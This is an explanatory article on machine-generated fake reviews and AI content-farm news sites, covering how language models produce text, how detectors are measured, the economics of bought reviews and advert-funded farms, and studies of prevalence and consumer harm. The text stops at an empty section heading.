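# Machine-generated news and product reviews: disinformation, spam and the detection of synthetic text

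## What generated news and reviews are, and why they cause concern

Machine-generated news and product reviews are articles and customer comments worded by a language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text how to continue the text a user gives it. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT can write a news story or a hotel review in seconds, at almost no cost. Many uses are harmless, as when newsrooms summarise football results or buyers correct the grammar in their reviews. The concern is text that misrepresents its source, such as a review with no customer behind it or a local report from a newsroom that doesn't exist.

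A chatbot can write a five-star review of a digital thermometer from the product's name and a request for enthusiasm. The review may praise how closely the readings matched the doctor's, though the person who posted it has never held the thermometer. Such reviews can cause concrete harm. *Tackling Fake and Misleading Reviews*, a policy paper from the British consumer organisation Which?, includes the account of a buyer whose thermometer, boosted by fake reviews, left them unable to tell whether they had Covid-19 symptoms. A person or a program may have written those reviews, but the harm is the same either way. The paper also cites UK government research estimating that 11–15% of reviews on widely used shopping sites, in the product categories it assessed, were fake.

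After the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, during the US presidential campaign, websites with names like "Atlanta Beacon" and "Arizona Observer" carried a story that Democrats were behind it. The story relied on a purported recording of Barack Obama in private conversation. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, concluded that AI had generated the audio. NDTV counted 171 bogus news sites in the network that spread the story, and Dawn, carrying the same report, added that the sites' articles appeared to be AI-rewritten versions of one story. A voter in Atlanta who came across the piece would have had reason to think that a local reporter had looked into it.

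### Generated, false and fake

Discussions of generated news and reviews tend not to separate the questions of who wrote the text, whether it is true, and whether it deceives readers about its source. The answer to one question doesn't settle the others, so each needs its own term. *Generated* text is text whose wording a language model produced, whether or not it is true. *False* text makes claims that don't match the facts. A *fake review* reports no genuine experience of the product or service, whoever or whatever wrote it. News has no equally settled term for deception about source, but the equivalent is a site that misleads readers about who publishes it and who did the reporting.

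An honest buyer might type rough notes about a kettle into a chatbot and post the polished version. The review is generated, because the model chose the words, but it isn't fake, because it comes from a real customer who has the kettle. Whether it is true depends on how closely the buyer reads it before posting. A model asked to improve "boils fast, bit loud" may well add that the handle stays cool, which the buyer never checked. Correcting three spellings doesn't make a review generated in any useful sense, but turning six words into a paragraph does, and there is no obvious place to draw the line between them.

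A review that someone is paid to invent is fake even though no machine generated it, and it might still be accurate if the product happens to be good. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes how sellers solicit five-star reviews in exchange for free products or commissions, often through Facebook. Definitions of a fake review vary. Osborne counts reviews that sellers obtain with free products as fake, whereas Which? would call some of them "incentivised" because the reviewer used the product but the reward biased the verdict. The UK government's definition, as reported in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), covers both human and AI writing and requires that a review lack a genuine experience and be designed to mislead.

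When most people think of generated reviews, they picture a review of a product that nobody bought. Such a review is fake, but not every sentence in it need be false. If it was generated from the seller's product description, it may give the correct battery life and weight but include the false claim that someone used the product for three weeks.

The hardest of the four is an accurate news summary that a model wrote and a website published without a label. An invented byline with a stock photograph plainly deceives readers about the source, but it is less clear that omitting a label does. Few readers of an automated weather bulletin would feel misled. On a page that otherwise looks like the work of reporters, however, most people will assume that a reporter wrote the piece, and the publisher knows this. It seems reasonable to call that a deception, though a milder one than the invented byline,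 and one that doesn't give readers false beliefs about the event itself.

Deceiving readers about a source also doesn't require a language model. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* traced at least six sites posing as state news outlets to One Nation, a political group, through disclosures in their ads on Meta's platforms. One of them, the Alaska Navigator, registered its web address on 20 March 2026 but displayed an article dated January. According to the site's source code, the article came from a tool that fills web pages with dummy content. The backdating made the outlet look established, and would have done so even if a person had written the article.

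This limits what a platform can do with a detector, meaning any program that estimates whether a text was generated. Even a detector that never made a mistake would flag the honest buyer's kettle review, the accurate news summary and the invented chatbot review, though only the last is clearly fraudulent. It would also miss the fraudulent review written by the paid human.

### How a language model produces text

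A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The model learns to score tokens by predicting the next token in existing text. GPT-2, which OpenAI introduced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages.

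The conversion from scores to probabilities usually has a setting called temperature, *T*. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The thermometer arrived" and, to keep things small, only three tokens can follow: "on" with probability 0.6, "quickly" with 0.3 and "damp" with 0.1. Those are the values at *T* = 1. Lowering *T* to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales, giving about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the likely word becomes likelier still. Another common setting, top-*k* sampling, keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and discards the rest. With *k* = 2, "damp" can never appear.

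Meng and colleagues point out that genuine reviews are full of typing errors, half-formed ideas and non-sequiturs, and that they depend on the local circumstances in which somebody bought or received the product. A buyer whose parcel sat in the rain, for example, would naturally write "damp". A model has received no product, but it can produce "I've had mine for three weeks" because such sentences are common in reviews, and nothing in the procedure checks whether anyone has owned the product for that long.

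This also produces the statistical traces. A word's surprise to a given model is −log₂ *p*, which is about 0.7 bits for "on" in the example and 3.3 for "damp". Text sampled from the likelier end of the distribution tends to have a lower and steadier average surprise than human writing, though no single word is enough to identify it. Small differences add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that human writers choose a word outside a model's top *k* one time in ten. If the choices are independent, the chance that a 50-word human review contains no such word is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent. A program that has the model's probabilities can check for such words immediately, but a reader doesn't have those probabilities and, reading for meaning, will notice nothing unusual.

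Detection is harder in practice because the check depends on having the right model and sampling settings. OpenAI found in its work on GPT-2 that detection accuracy depends heavily on the sampling method, and that the output of larger models is harder to classify. Developers now also train chat models on human judgements of their answers, which shifts the models' word choices again and leaves habits of phrasing and structure that have little to do with a top-*k* cutoff.

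### Measuring detection

Suppose a detector examines 100 reviews, of which 20 are generated and 80 are human.

| | Flagged as generated | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Human | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of generated texts that the detector catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are generated, here 16 of 24, or about 67%. If a moderator deletes everything flagged, a third of the deleted reviews will be human. *F1*, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector can't get a high F1 by flagging everything.

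Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 88% here. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that labelled every review as human would score 80% without catching a single generated one. *Chance level* is the score expected from guessing. A coin toss averages 50% accuracy whatever the mix of texts, so the 50.8% that Meng and colleagues measured for people judging product reviews indicates almost no ability to tell generated reviews from human ones.

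The *base rate* is the share of all texts on a platform that are generated, 20% in the table. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on it, so long as the texts themselves stay similar. Precision does. Writing *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

On a site where only 2% of reviews are generated, a detector that catches 80% of generated reviews and wrongly flags 10% of human ones has a precision of 14% and an F1 of 0.24. Out of 1,000 reviews, it catches 16 of the 20 generated ones but also flags 98 of the 980 human ones. The same detector would score higher on both measures if more of the reviews were generated. A published precision or F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test texts were generated.

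### The GPT-2 release and what followed

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a much smaller version, withholding the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The misuses it feared included misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. It did not list fake reviews, but it noted that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned, or trained further, on Amazon reviews to write new ones for a given star rating and product category. By May, OpenAI was citing this review generator as a factor in its release decisions.

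The decision split researchers. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction among academics in language processing as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special and that withholding it was a way to generate media hype. By contrast, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that comparisons with older tools like Photoshop overlooked how easy fabrication had become and how much people now relied on social media for the truth. OpenAI conceded that others could reproduce the work and hoped mainly to allow time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

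OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November, and MIT Technology Review credited its research partners with quantifying threats that had been speculative. Cornell University researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a disinformation team would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's output. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

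Its findings on detection have held up well. In August OpenAI reported that existing methods had accuracy in the low to mid-90s and estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99%. Accuracy must be that high because when generated text is rare, false flags can outnumber correct ones. If 1% of texts are generated and a detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, about five in six of the texts it flags were written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, roughly one in eleven were.

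GPT-2 seems to have done little damage, much as the critics expected. The misuse on OpenAI's list came later, with stronger models that anyone could use through a web page once ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024), a NewsGuard article, describes AI-generated sites that pose as local news outlets while real ones run short of money. Many of these sites are AI content farms, websites that publish mostly generated articles without saying so and look like the work of human journalists.

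Chatbots now spread the content of such sites as well as helping to write it, a risk that no list from 2019 included. Days before the US midterm elections, Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR on sites of unknown origin that posed as local news in key House races. ChatGPT was drawing on these sites in its responses, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate may take in a story from one of these sites without visiting it.

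## How generated reviews are made, posted and paid for

A fake local news site needs a web address and a supply of articles, whereas a fake review needs only a few sentences but must be posted from an account on another company's platform. The review carries more weight if the platform can confirm that the account holder bought the product. Language models have made writing reviews almost free, but they have done much less to reduce the cost of accounts and purchases. The older trade in human-written reviews is therefore still the best guide to how the business works.

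### The market that came first

Most of the demand comes from sellers who want praise for their own products, though a firm can also pay for one-star reviews of a rival. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. On an average day between late March and October 2020, they found about 23 such groups, each with around 16,000 members and 568 new requests for reviews. Facebook deleted groups periodically, but new ones soon appeared. The researchers sent assistants into the groups to identify about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews, then followed them on Amazon.

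A seller posted a photograph of the product with a request for reviews. The reviewer found the product on Amazon using keywords from the seller, bought it at the normal price and left a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the money through PayPal. For about 15% of products the seller added a commission, which averaged $6.24. That is less than a dollar per review across all products, so reviewers were paid mainly with the free product. Sellers accepted only people in the United States with an Amazon account and a history of reviews, and they encouraged long reviews with photographs. Because the reviewer had bought the product on Amazon, the review was labelled "Verified Purchase".

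Most sellers in this market sought fake reviews for products that had been on sale for some time and were well rated. The median product had been on Amazon for about five months, and sellers sought fake reviews in the first month for only 94 of the 1,500 products. When recruiting began, the average rating was 4.4 stars, slightly higher than that of competing products, but sales had typically been falling in the preceding weeks. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands.

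Besides Facebook groups, the trade uses specialised websites that coordinate people or bots to post reviews, according to Osborne. Osborne also describes reported cases of Canadian professional practices that paid for fake reviews on Google. Many brokers and sellers operate outside Canada, which makes them hard for its regulators to reach. Honest sellers with no recourse are tempted to buy reviews themselves.

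### What a language model makes cheaper

If the seller of the digital thermometer from the earlier example wants thirty reviews, a broker, a writing tool or the recruits can give a chat model the details from the product listing and the desired star rating. The rating changes the probability of every word that follows, so a one-star request makes words like "stopped" and "refund" more likely, while a five-star request favors "accurate" and "easy". Because the model picks words at random according to these probabilities, it can produce thirty reviews that contain the same facts but have few sentences in common. GPT-2 needed fine-tuning on Amazon reviews to do this, but current chat models don't.

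The saving is real because bad writing used to give fakes away. Amazon's filters are more likely to catch reviews by bots, or by low-paid foreign workers with limited English, than those by recruited American customers, according to He and colleagues. Alma Economics' *Fake Online Reviews Research* (2023), the UK government study behind the 11–15% figure that Which? cites, describes a review that is very unlikely to be genuine because it copies several sentences word for word from an earlier one. With a model, sellers don't need to copy, and they can produce fluent reviews in languages they don't speak.

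A seller using generated text still needs an American customer with a history of reviews, who has to buy the thermometer and be refunded. In the Facebook market, the product made up most of the cost of a review. Generated text saves the recruit a few minutes there, and its main effect may be that each recruit can take on more products.

Sellers draw on a small pool of paid reviewers, so the products they promote end up linked to one another, which can make the reviewers easier to detect. Alma Economics treated each product as a point in a network and joined two products if they had a reviewer in common. If a thermometer shares reviewers with a humidifier, a yoga mat and a dash-cam, those three neighbours form three possible pairs. The thermometer's *clustering coefficient* is 1 if shared reviewers join all three pairs and 0 if they join none. The coefficient tends to be low when the reviewers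 are ordinary shoppers, since people who buy thermometers have little else in common, while a pool of paid reviewers working for the same sellers pushes it up.

Alma Economics trained a classifier on the Facebook data that He and colleagues had collected, and the clustering coefficient was one of its two most informative measures. The researchers dropped measures of sentiment, parts of speech and word frequency because they added no predictive power. The training data predate ChatGPT, so this result doesn't show whether such measures would help detect generated reviews. But a network of shared reviewers looks the same whether a person or a model writes the reviews. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews*, a researcher in the field gives the same reason for examining these networks, which is that sellers necessarily buy reviews from a relatively small number of people.

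Writing the text makes up a larger share of the cost of a fake review on platforms that don't require a purchase. Installing a free app, for example, costs the reviewer nothing. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* describes several cases from 2024 on such platforms. The software company DoubleVerify reported a significant increase in phone and television apps with generated reviews, which were often posted to persuade people to install software that could hijack the device or run ads constantly. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that subscribers to the writing tool Rytr had used it to produce hundreds and perhaps thousands of reviews, some of them for garage door repair companies.

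Generated text can also help fraudsters build trusted accounts. Max Spero, who runs the detection company Pangram Labs, told ABC News that many generated reviews on Yelp seemed to come from people trying to post enough to earn its "Elite" badge. The badge brings invitations to events and makes a fraudster's profile look more trustworthy. On sites like Yelp, where text alone earns standing, language models make trusted accounts cheaper to build, while on Amazon they remain expensive.

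### What sellers get for their money

When recruiting began, the weekly average rating of the products in the Facebook study rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. For the products whose unit sales He and colleagues could estimate, sales rose from around 16 units a week to about 20, although the recruits' own purchases account for some of the increase. The products also climbed Amazon's search results. The gain in ratings began to fade after two weeks and sales fell once recruiting stopped, but the better search position lasted for at least two months.

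These are before-and-after comparisons, and sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at about the same time. To isolate the effect of the reviews, the researchers used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy, and concluded that manipulating ratings has a large causal effect on sales. Amazon deleted many of the reviews, but the median deletion came 53 days after posting, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days.

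The Facebook data are evidence against some economists' argument that a market in fake reviews might do little harm. They argue that a good product with no reputation has the most to gain from a few bought reviews, because the customers they attract will like it and review it well. Fake reviews would then work much like advertising, and high-quality sellers would buy the most. But after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. The rise was steepest for products on sale for less than 60 days, which should fit the theory best, and two months later more than 20% of their ratings were one-star. Some of those buyers may have been trying to correct an inflated rating rather than describing a terrible product, but the product had still disappointed them.

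### How many reviews are fake, and how many are generated

Estimates of fake reviews and of generated reviews often appear side by side, though they measure different things. Alma Economics used its classifier on 2.1 million reviews to estimate the share of fakes. The Transparency Company, which sells detection, published figures from its own software in a 2024 press release, *$300 Billion in Estimated Annual Consumer Harm Linked to Fake Reviews*. In *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, Spero (2025) ran his company's detector on reviews of Amazon bestsellers.

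| Estimate | What it counts | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alma Economics, 2023 | Fake reviews | 2.1 million product reviews on nine e-commerce platforms popular in the UK | 11–15% in three common categories |
| The Transparency Company, 2024 | Fake reviews | 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services | Nearly 14%, or about 10 million |
| ABC News, reporting the same company's count | Partly or wholly generated reviews | The same 73 million | 2.3 million, or about 3% |
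| Spero, 2025 | Generated reviews | 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 Amazon bestsellers | 909, or 3% |

The British estimate has the most transparent method. Its training data come from a real market in bought reviews, whereas some earlier classifiers learned from artificial fakes or from whatever a platform had chosen to filter. But the data show only which products bought reviews, not which of their reviews were bought. They also cover only Amazon sellers who recruited Americans on Facebook, so a classifier trained on them may miss a shop owner who writes reviews of her own shop. There were no labelled fakes from the nine platforms to check the result against. Alma Economics rounds its finding down and says that at least one review in ten is probably fake. That seems fair, provided readers don't take "fake" to mean "machine-generated".

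The Transparency Company's figures deserve less weight, because its algorithms are proprietary and it benefits if the problem is large. Its claim that generated reviews have grown by 80% a month since June 2023 is also hard to reconcile with its other claims. Seventeen months of growth at that rate would multiply the monthly number by more than 20,000, so a total of 2.3 million would imply only about 50 generated reviews in the first month. But the company told ABC News that they began to appear in large numbers in mid-2023. Rapid growth is plausible, but that rate can't have held for the whole period.

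Spero also sells a detector, but his sample is easier to interpret. He found that 74% of the generated reviews gave five stars, against 59% of human ones, and that 93% of them had the "Verified Purchase" badge. This fits the refund scheme, in which paid reviewers actually buy the product, but it fits equally well with satisfied customers who asked a chatbot to tidy up their remarks, which Amazon allows if the review reflects a genuine experience. Spero acknowledges both possibilities and argues that the difference doesn't matter because the review may be inaccurate in either case, but it matters a great deal for counting fraudulent reviews.

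The detector's own errors add to the uncertainty. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b* as before, the share of reviews it flags is *q* = *rb* + *f*(1 − *b*). Solving for the true share gives

*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The detector flagged 3.03% of the reviews in Spero's sample. If it caught 90% of generated reviews and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human ones, the true share of generated reviews would be about 3.3%. If it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 2%, the share would be about 1.8%, and if it caught 50% and wrongly flagged 0.5%, it would be about 5.1%. These error rates are only illustrations.

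Finding *r* and *f* for reviews in the wild would require a sample of real reviews whose origin is certain, and nobody has one. A published review doesn't show who worded it or whether the poster ever used the product. Researchers outside the platforms see only the reviews left after the platforms have removed suspected fakes. The platforms also have purchase records and data on patterns of behaviour, and Amazon has said that outsiders fall short because they lack such data. But a platform knows only about the fakes it has caught, and a recruit who really bought the product looks like any other customer in the purchase records. Infiltrating the market, as He and colleagues did, gives much better evidence of fakery, but only for sellers who recruit where the researchers are looking. It also wouldn't reveal whether a reviewer had used a chatbot.

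*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) looks for signs of AI-written fakes across large groups of reviews, without judging individual ones. It uses 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews of businesses from 2023 and 2024, and ten dates on which OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. Trustpilot ties "verified" reviews to a confirmed transaction or experience, and about 40% of the reviews were unverified. If people were using OpenAI's models to write fakes, the unverified reviews should change just after those dates and the verified ones should not. The researchers therefore compared the week before each date with the week after it for both groups, and subtracted the change in verified reviews from the change in unverified ones. This design, known as difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups alike.

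After these dates, the share of one-star ratings among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star ratings fell by 0.46 points. The effect was strongest three to five days after the event. It came mainly from new model releases; price cuts alone had little detectable effect. After new releases, companies also became slightly more likely to receive 20 to 99 reviews of one type in a single day. Lerman and colleagues interpret the pattern as firms using better models to attack competitors, perhaps because a platform can easily see who benefits from fake praise but not who ordered a complaint.

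This is some of the best evidence so far that generated reviews affect a real marketplace, but it is indirect, and the effect is small. If the shift applied evenly to every review, it would mean roughly 1,900 extra one-star reviews among 560,000 unverified ones. Lerman and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, since they can see only responses to sudden changes and only reviews that survived Trustpilot's filters. However, neither the total number of reviews nor the similarity of their wording changed significantly, though one might have expected the similarity to increase. The design also can't exclude a more innocent explanation. A new model makes it easier for angry customers to write complaints, and they may be more likely to post without verification. Changes in Trustpilot's filtering could also contribute, though the researchers think this less likely because the effects were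 concentrated among companies with very few or very many reviews.

### What fake reviews cost buyers

The evidence on harm is stronger than the evidence on prevalence, because researchers can plant fake reviews themselves. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (2023), Akesson, Hahn and colleagues had 10,000 UK adults shop on a site that looked like Amazon. Each participant picked a category (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners) and then chose one of five products at the same price. Which? funded the research and had tested the products, rating one a "Best Buy" and one a "Don't Buy", but participants did not see these ratings. Some participants, selected at random, received the product they had chosen, so everyone had a reason to choose carefully.

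One group saw only genuine reviews that matched the quality of the products, and roughly one participant in ten chose the worst one, the Don't Buy product. For a second group, the researchers raised that product's rating to 4.8 stars, an average increase of 1.43, which also moved it up the search page. This made participants 5.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, an increase of 55%. A third group saw the same inflated rating along with fake written reviews, which the researchers had adapted from reviews on Amazon. The product's share rose by about another 6 points, to more than one in five.

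Akesson and colleagues estimated the cost of these mistakes by asking a separate sample of 1,000 adults, who had full information about the products, how much they would pay for each. If someone values the best headphones at $30 and the worst at $10, a fake review that leads them to buy the worst instead of the best costs them $20. By this measure, inflated stars and fake text together cost shoppers about 12 cents per dollar spent. Frequent online shoppers were more affected than occasional ones, so experience seems to offer little protection. A banner that warned of fake reviews and gave tips for spotting them reduced the loss by 44%.

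The 12-cent figure describes one unfavourable situation, in which every shopper in the third group saw fake reviews on the worst of five products, had to choose a product, and faced fixed prices. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, estimated the effect across a market. They combined data on products whose sellers bought reviews through Facebook with a model of how Amazon shoppers form beliefs about quality, then simulated the same market without the fake reviews. They estimated a net loss of about 24 cents per purchase, or 1% of the median price.

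Competition helps explain why the net loss is so much smaller than the damage to the shoppers whom the fakes mislead, at 1% against 12%. In the model, fake reviews let the median dishonest seller charge 23 cents more but pushed the median honest seller to charge 6 cents less. Shoppers who know that some ratings are false also give less weight to all ratings, so good products find it harder to stand out and sellers have to compete harder on price. In a survey by Gandhi and colleagues, Amazon shoppers had a reasonable idea of how common fake reviews are but were poor at telling which products they had been bought for.

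Whether Amazon benefits from fake reviews is less clear. Gandhi and colleagues concluded in the 2024 version of their paper that Amazon would lose a little revenue if it got rid of them. In the 2025 version they concluded that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but that its incentive to police them is limited.

A second British experiment compared well-written and poorly written fake reviews. Alma Economics asked 4,900 online shoppers to choose among three similar products, some of which had fake reviews written by the research team. Well-written fakes made people 3.1% more likely to buy the product, and 9.2% more likely if it cost over £80. Poorly written ones made them 5.3% less likely to buy it. Participants weren't spending their own money, so they may have taken less care than usual. From these results Alma Economics estimated the annual harm to UK consumers at £50 million to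 £312 million, counting only the text of reviews of physical products and not inflated star ratings. The Transparency Company's figure of $300 billion a year, for three service industries in the United States, is several hundred times the top of that range. Services such as legal work and roofing cost more than most products bought online, and the United States has about five times as many people as the UK, but losses per customer would still have to be very large to explain the difference.

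The earlier experiment did not find the penalty for bad writing. Akesson and colleagues showed one group absurdly suspicious reviews, including some that praised a face cream on the page of an unrelated product and some whose writers admitted that they had been offered money. These had much the same effect as the more ordinary fakes. But the product also had 4.8 stars and a high place on the search page, and this group was less likely to report having read the reviews. It seems that people who look mainly at the stars hardly notice bad writing, while people who compare products with similar ratings read the text and hold clumsy fakes against the seller.

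None of these studies measured the harm from generated reviews separately from the harm from human-written fakes. Akesson and colleagues ran their experiment in February 2020 with text adapted from Amazon, and the Alma Economics team wrote its own fakes. He and colleagues, like Gandhi and colleagues, used market data on products that recruited reviewers on Facebook before ChatGPT existed. Lerman and colleagues cover the relevant period but have data on ratings, not purchases. A direct test would show shoppers human-written and generated fakes for the same product, at the same star rating, and compare what they buy.

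Until someone does that, the nearest thing to evidence is the difference between well-written and poorly written fakes in the Alma Economics experiment. A model that makes a clumsy fake fluent could make it attract buyers instead of driving them away. Sellers with little English or no access to good writers would gain the most, while those who already recruited American customers to write long reviews with photographs would gain much less.

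## How generated news is made, spread and paid for

The obvious customer for a fake review is the seller whose product it praises. Generated news usually doesn't promote a product, so the money behind it comes from elsewhere. Some publishers earn money from adverts beside the text, while others spend it to influence what readers believe about a war, a candidate or a government. Both can use the same models and page templates, but a site that relies on adverts has to earn more than it costs to run, whereas a government that pays for propaganda can publish at a loss for years.

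### Publishing for advertising money

AI content farms need stories, and other people's reporting is the cheapest source. In early 2024 the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach began receiving Google Alerts that led to news sites he had never heard of, and found that their journalists didn't exist. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that some of the articles were French translations of pieces from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, and others were AI paraphrases of work by real reporters. The practice also reaches quite small places. Howard (2026) reports in *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* that the company Prism News uses AI to rewrite local reporting in northern Michigan, and that its output includes a story about a chicken farm.

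An operator can automate all of this. A program watches real news sites for new articles, sends each one to a language model with an instruction to reword it, and posts the result. On some sites, nobody seems to read the articles before they are posted. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the running list of such sites that Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues maintain for NewsGuard, treats chatbot error messages left in articles as evidence that no editor checked them.

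Other operators publish false stories. In October 2025 a content farm named News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. NewsGuard (2026) pointed out that Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. Inventing stories makes some commercial sense, because a made-up story has no rivals until other sites pick it up, while a rewritten report competes with the original and every other copy.

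The Coca-Cola story carried adverts for Expedia, AT&T, YouTube and several other large brands, and probably none of them chose to be there. Many content farms earn their money from *programmatic advertising*, in which software sells the space on a page as the page loads. The site sends out some information about the reader, advertisers' programs bid for the space, and the winner's advert appears. The site keeps part of the price. An advertiser that has not excluded such sites may never learn what the article beside its advert was about. NewsGuard had earlier counted 141 major brands whose adverts appeared on content farms within two months.

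Language models suit this business because they make articles cheap to produce. If a site keeps $2 for every 1,000 page views, an article that costs *c* dollars to produce breaks even after 500*c* views. If a developer charges $10 for a million tokens of output, an article of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, costs one cent and breaks even after 5 views. An article by a freelance writer who charges $20 needs 10,000 views. These prices are illustrative and leave out hosting and the operator's time, but no plausible change to them would close a gap of two thousand to one.

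The gap matters most because publishers can't reliably predict which stories will attract readers. If a site publishes 1,000 articles in a month, and ten get 2,000 views each while the rest get 20 each, it gets 39,800 views and earns about $80. A site that paid $20 per article would lose more than $19,900, while one that paid a cent would make about $70, and even its 990 least-read articles would cover their cost. The sensible policy for a site paying a cent per article is to publish as much as it can and let search engines and news feeds determine which articles get read. This fits NewsGuard's observation that content farms tend to publish dozens of articles a day.

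Still, $70 a month is a small income. When articles cost almost nothing to produce, the hard part is getting people to see them, just as a seller with unlimited free reviews still needs accounts that can post them. Operators try to get their articles into search results and feeds like Google Discover, which shows phone users articles they haven't searched for. They also build *link farms*, networks of sites that link to one another so that search engines rank them higher. According to Jordaan, fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites that Manach has found. Even if "most" means only half of 15,000, that is an average of at least 25 sites each. An operator who has learned how to get articles into a feed can apparently do so repeatedly.

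### Counting the sites

By March 2026 NewsGuard had identified 3,006 AI content farms in 16 languages, and it was adding 300 to 500 a month. Its detection system uses three criteria that match the earlier definition of a content farm: the site publishes substantial generated content, does not clearly disclose it, and looks like human journalism. A detector from Pangram Labs tests for the first, and NewsGuard's analysts then review the results and remove false positives. Sadeghi and colleagues list a fourth condition, strong evidence that the site publishes without significant human oversight. This condition is reasonable but the hardest for software to test, since a detector can estimate whether a model worded an article but not whether an editor read it.

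The rate of growth is harder to interpret than the total. A full year at 300 new sites a month would have added 3,600, more than the whole list in March, so the rate must have risen steeply towards the end of that year. Content farms may have been multiplying faster, or the new automated system that NewsGuard announced with the figure may have found existing farms more quickly. If the list kept growing at the lower rate of 300 a month, it would pass 5,000 by mid-October 2026.

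NewsGuard sells this data to advertisers who want to keep their adverts off such sites, and Pangram sells the detector, so both companies gain if the problem looks large. But NewsGuard's total of 3,006 sites in 16 languages seems much more likely to be too low than too high. Manach counted 15,000 sites, all of them French, which is five times as many, though the two counts may rest on different definitions.

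### Buying an established name

A new site needs time to build a history with search engines. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, an investigation for the technology site Futurism, that Brown Brothers Media, a company run by three Australian-linked brothers, avoided this delay by acquiring publications already known for covering subjects like space travel, parenting or business. The company then filled them with generated articles, many thousands a month by the reporters' count. Former insiders told the reporters that it had dismissed a large share of its writers in 2024 as it took up generative AI.

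Brown Brothers Media started in the early 2020s with a few brands, several of which the brothers had founded themselves. Harrison Dupré (2026) found in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* that the company bought more sites as it automated more of the writing. On Space Daily, one of the sites it bought, the company invented a NASA engineer and published articles under her name, according to Tangermann (2026) in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*.

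In 2025 Brown Brothers Media claimed more than 50 million page views a month across its network. At the $2 rate from the earlier example, that would bring in $100,000 a month. If the company published 10,000 articles a month, paying writers $20 for each would cost $200,000, twice the income, while generating them at one cent each would cost $100. The traffic figure is the company's own, and the calculation ignores the price of the acquired titles, but it suggests why a failing publication could be worth more to a content farm than to its previous owner.

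Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) reported in a follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, that the company's titles often held the top positions in the "For You" tab of Google News. Their headlines were extremely long and emotionally manipulative, and many were slight variations on the same story. Under the publish-everything policy, each variation was another chance to appear in the feed.

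Google at first gave the reporters only a generic comment and seemed to take no lasting action. That appeared to change after the investigation came out, and by 30 September 2026 Brown Brothers Media, which depended heavily on Google for distribution, had stopped publishing, at least temporarily. A few days later Google updated its guidelines to forbid fake bylines and AI-generated headshots (Christian, 2026, *Google Updates Guidelines to Punish Sites That Use Fake Bylines*).

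### Generated text in real newspapers

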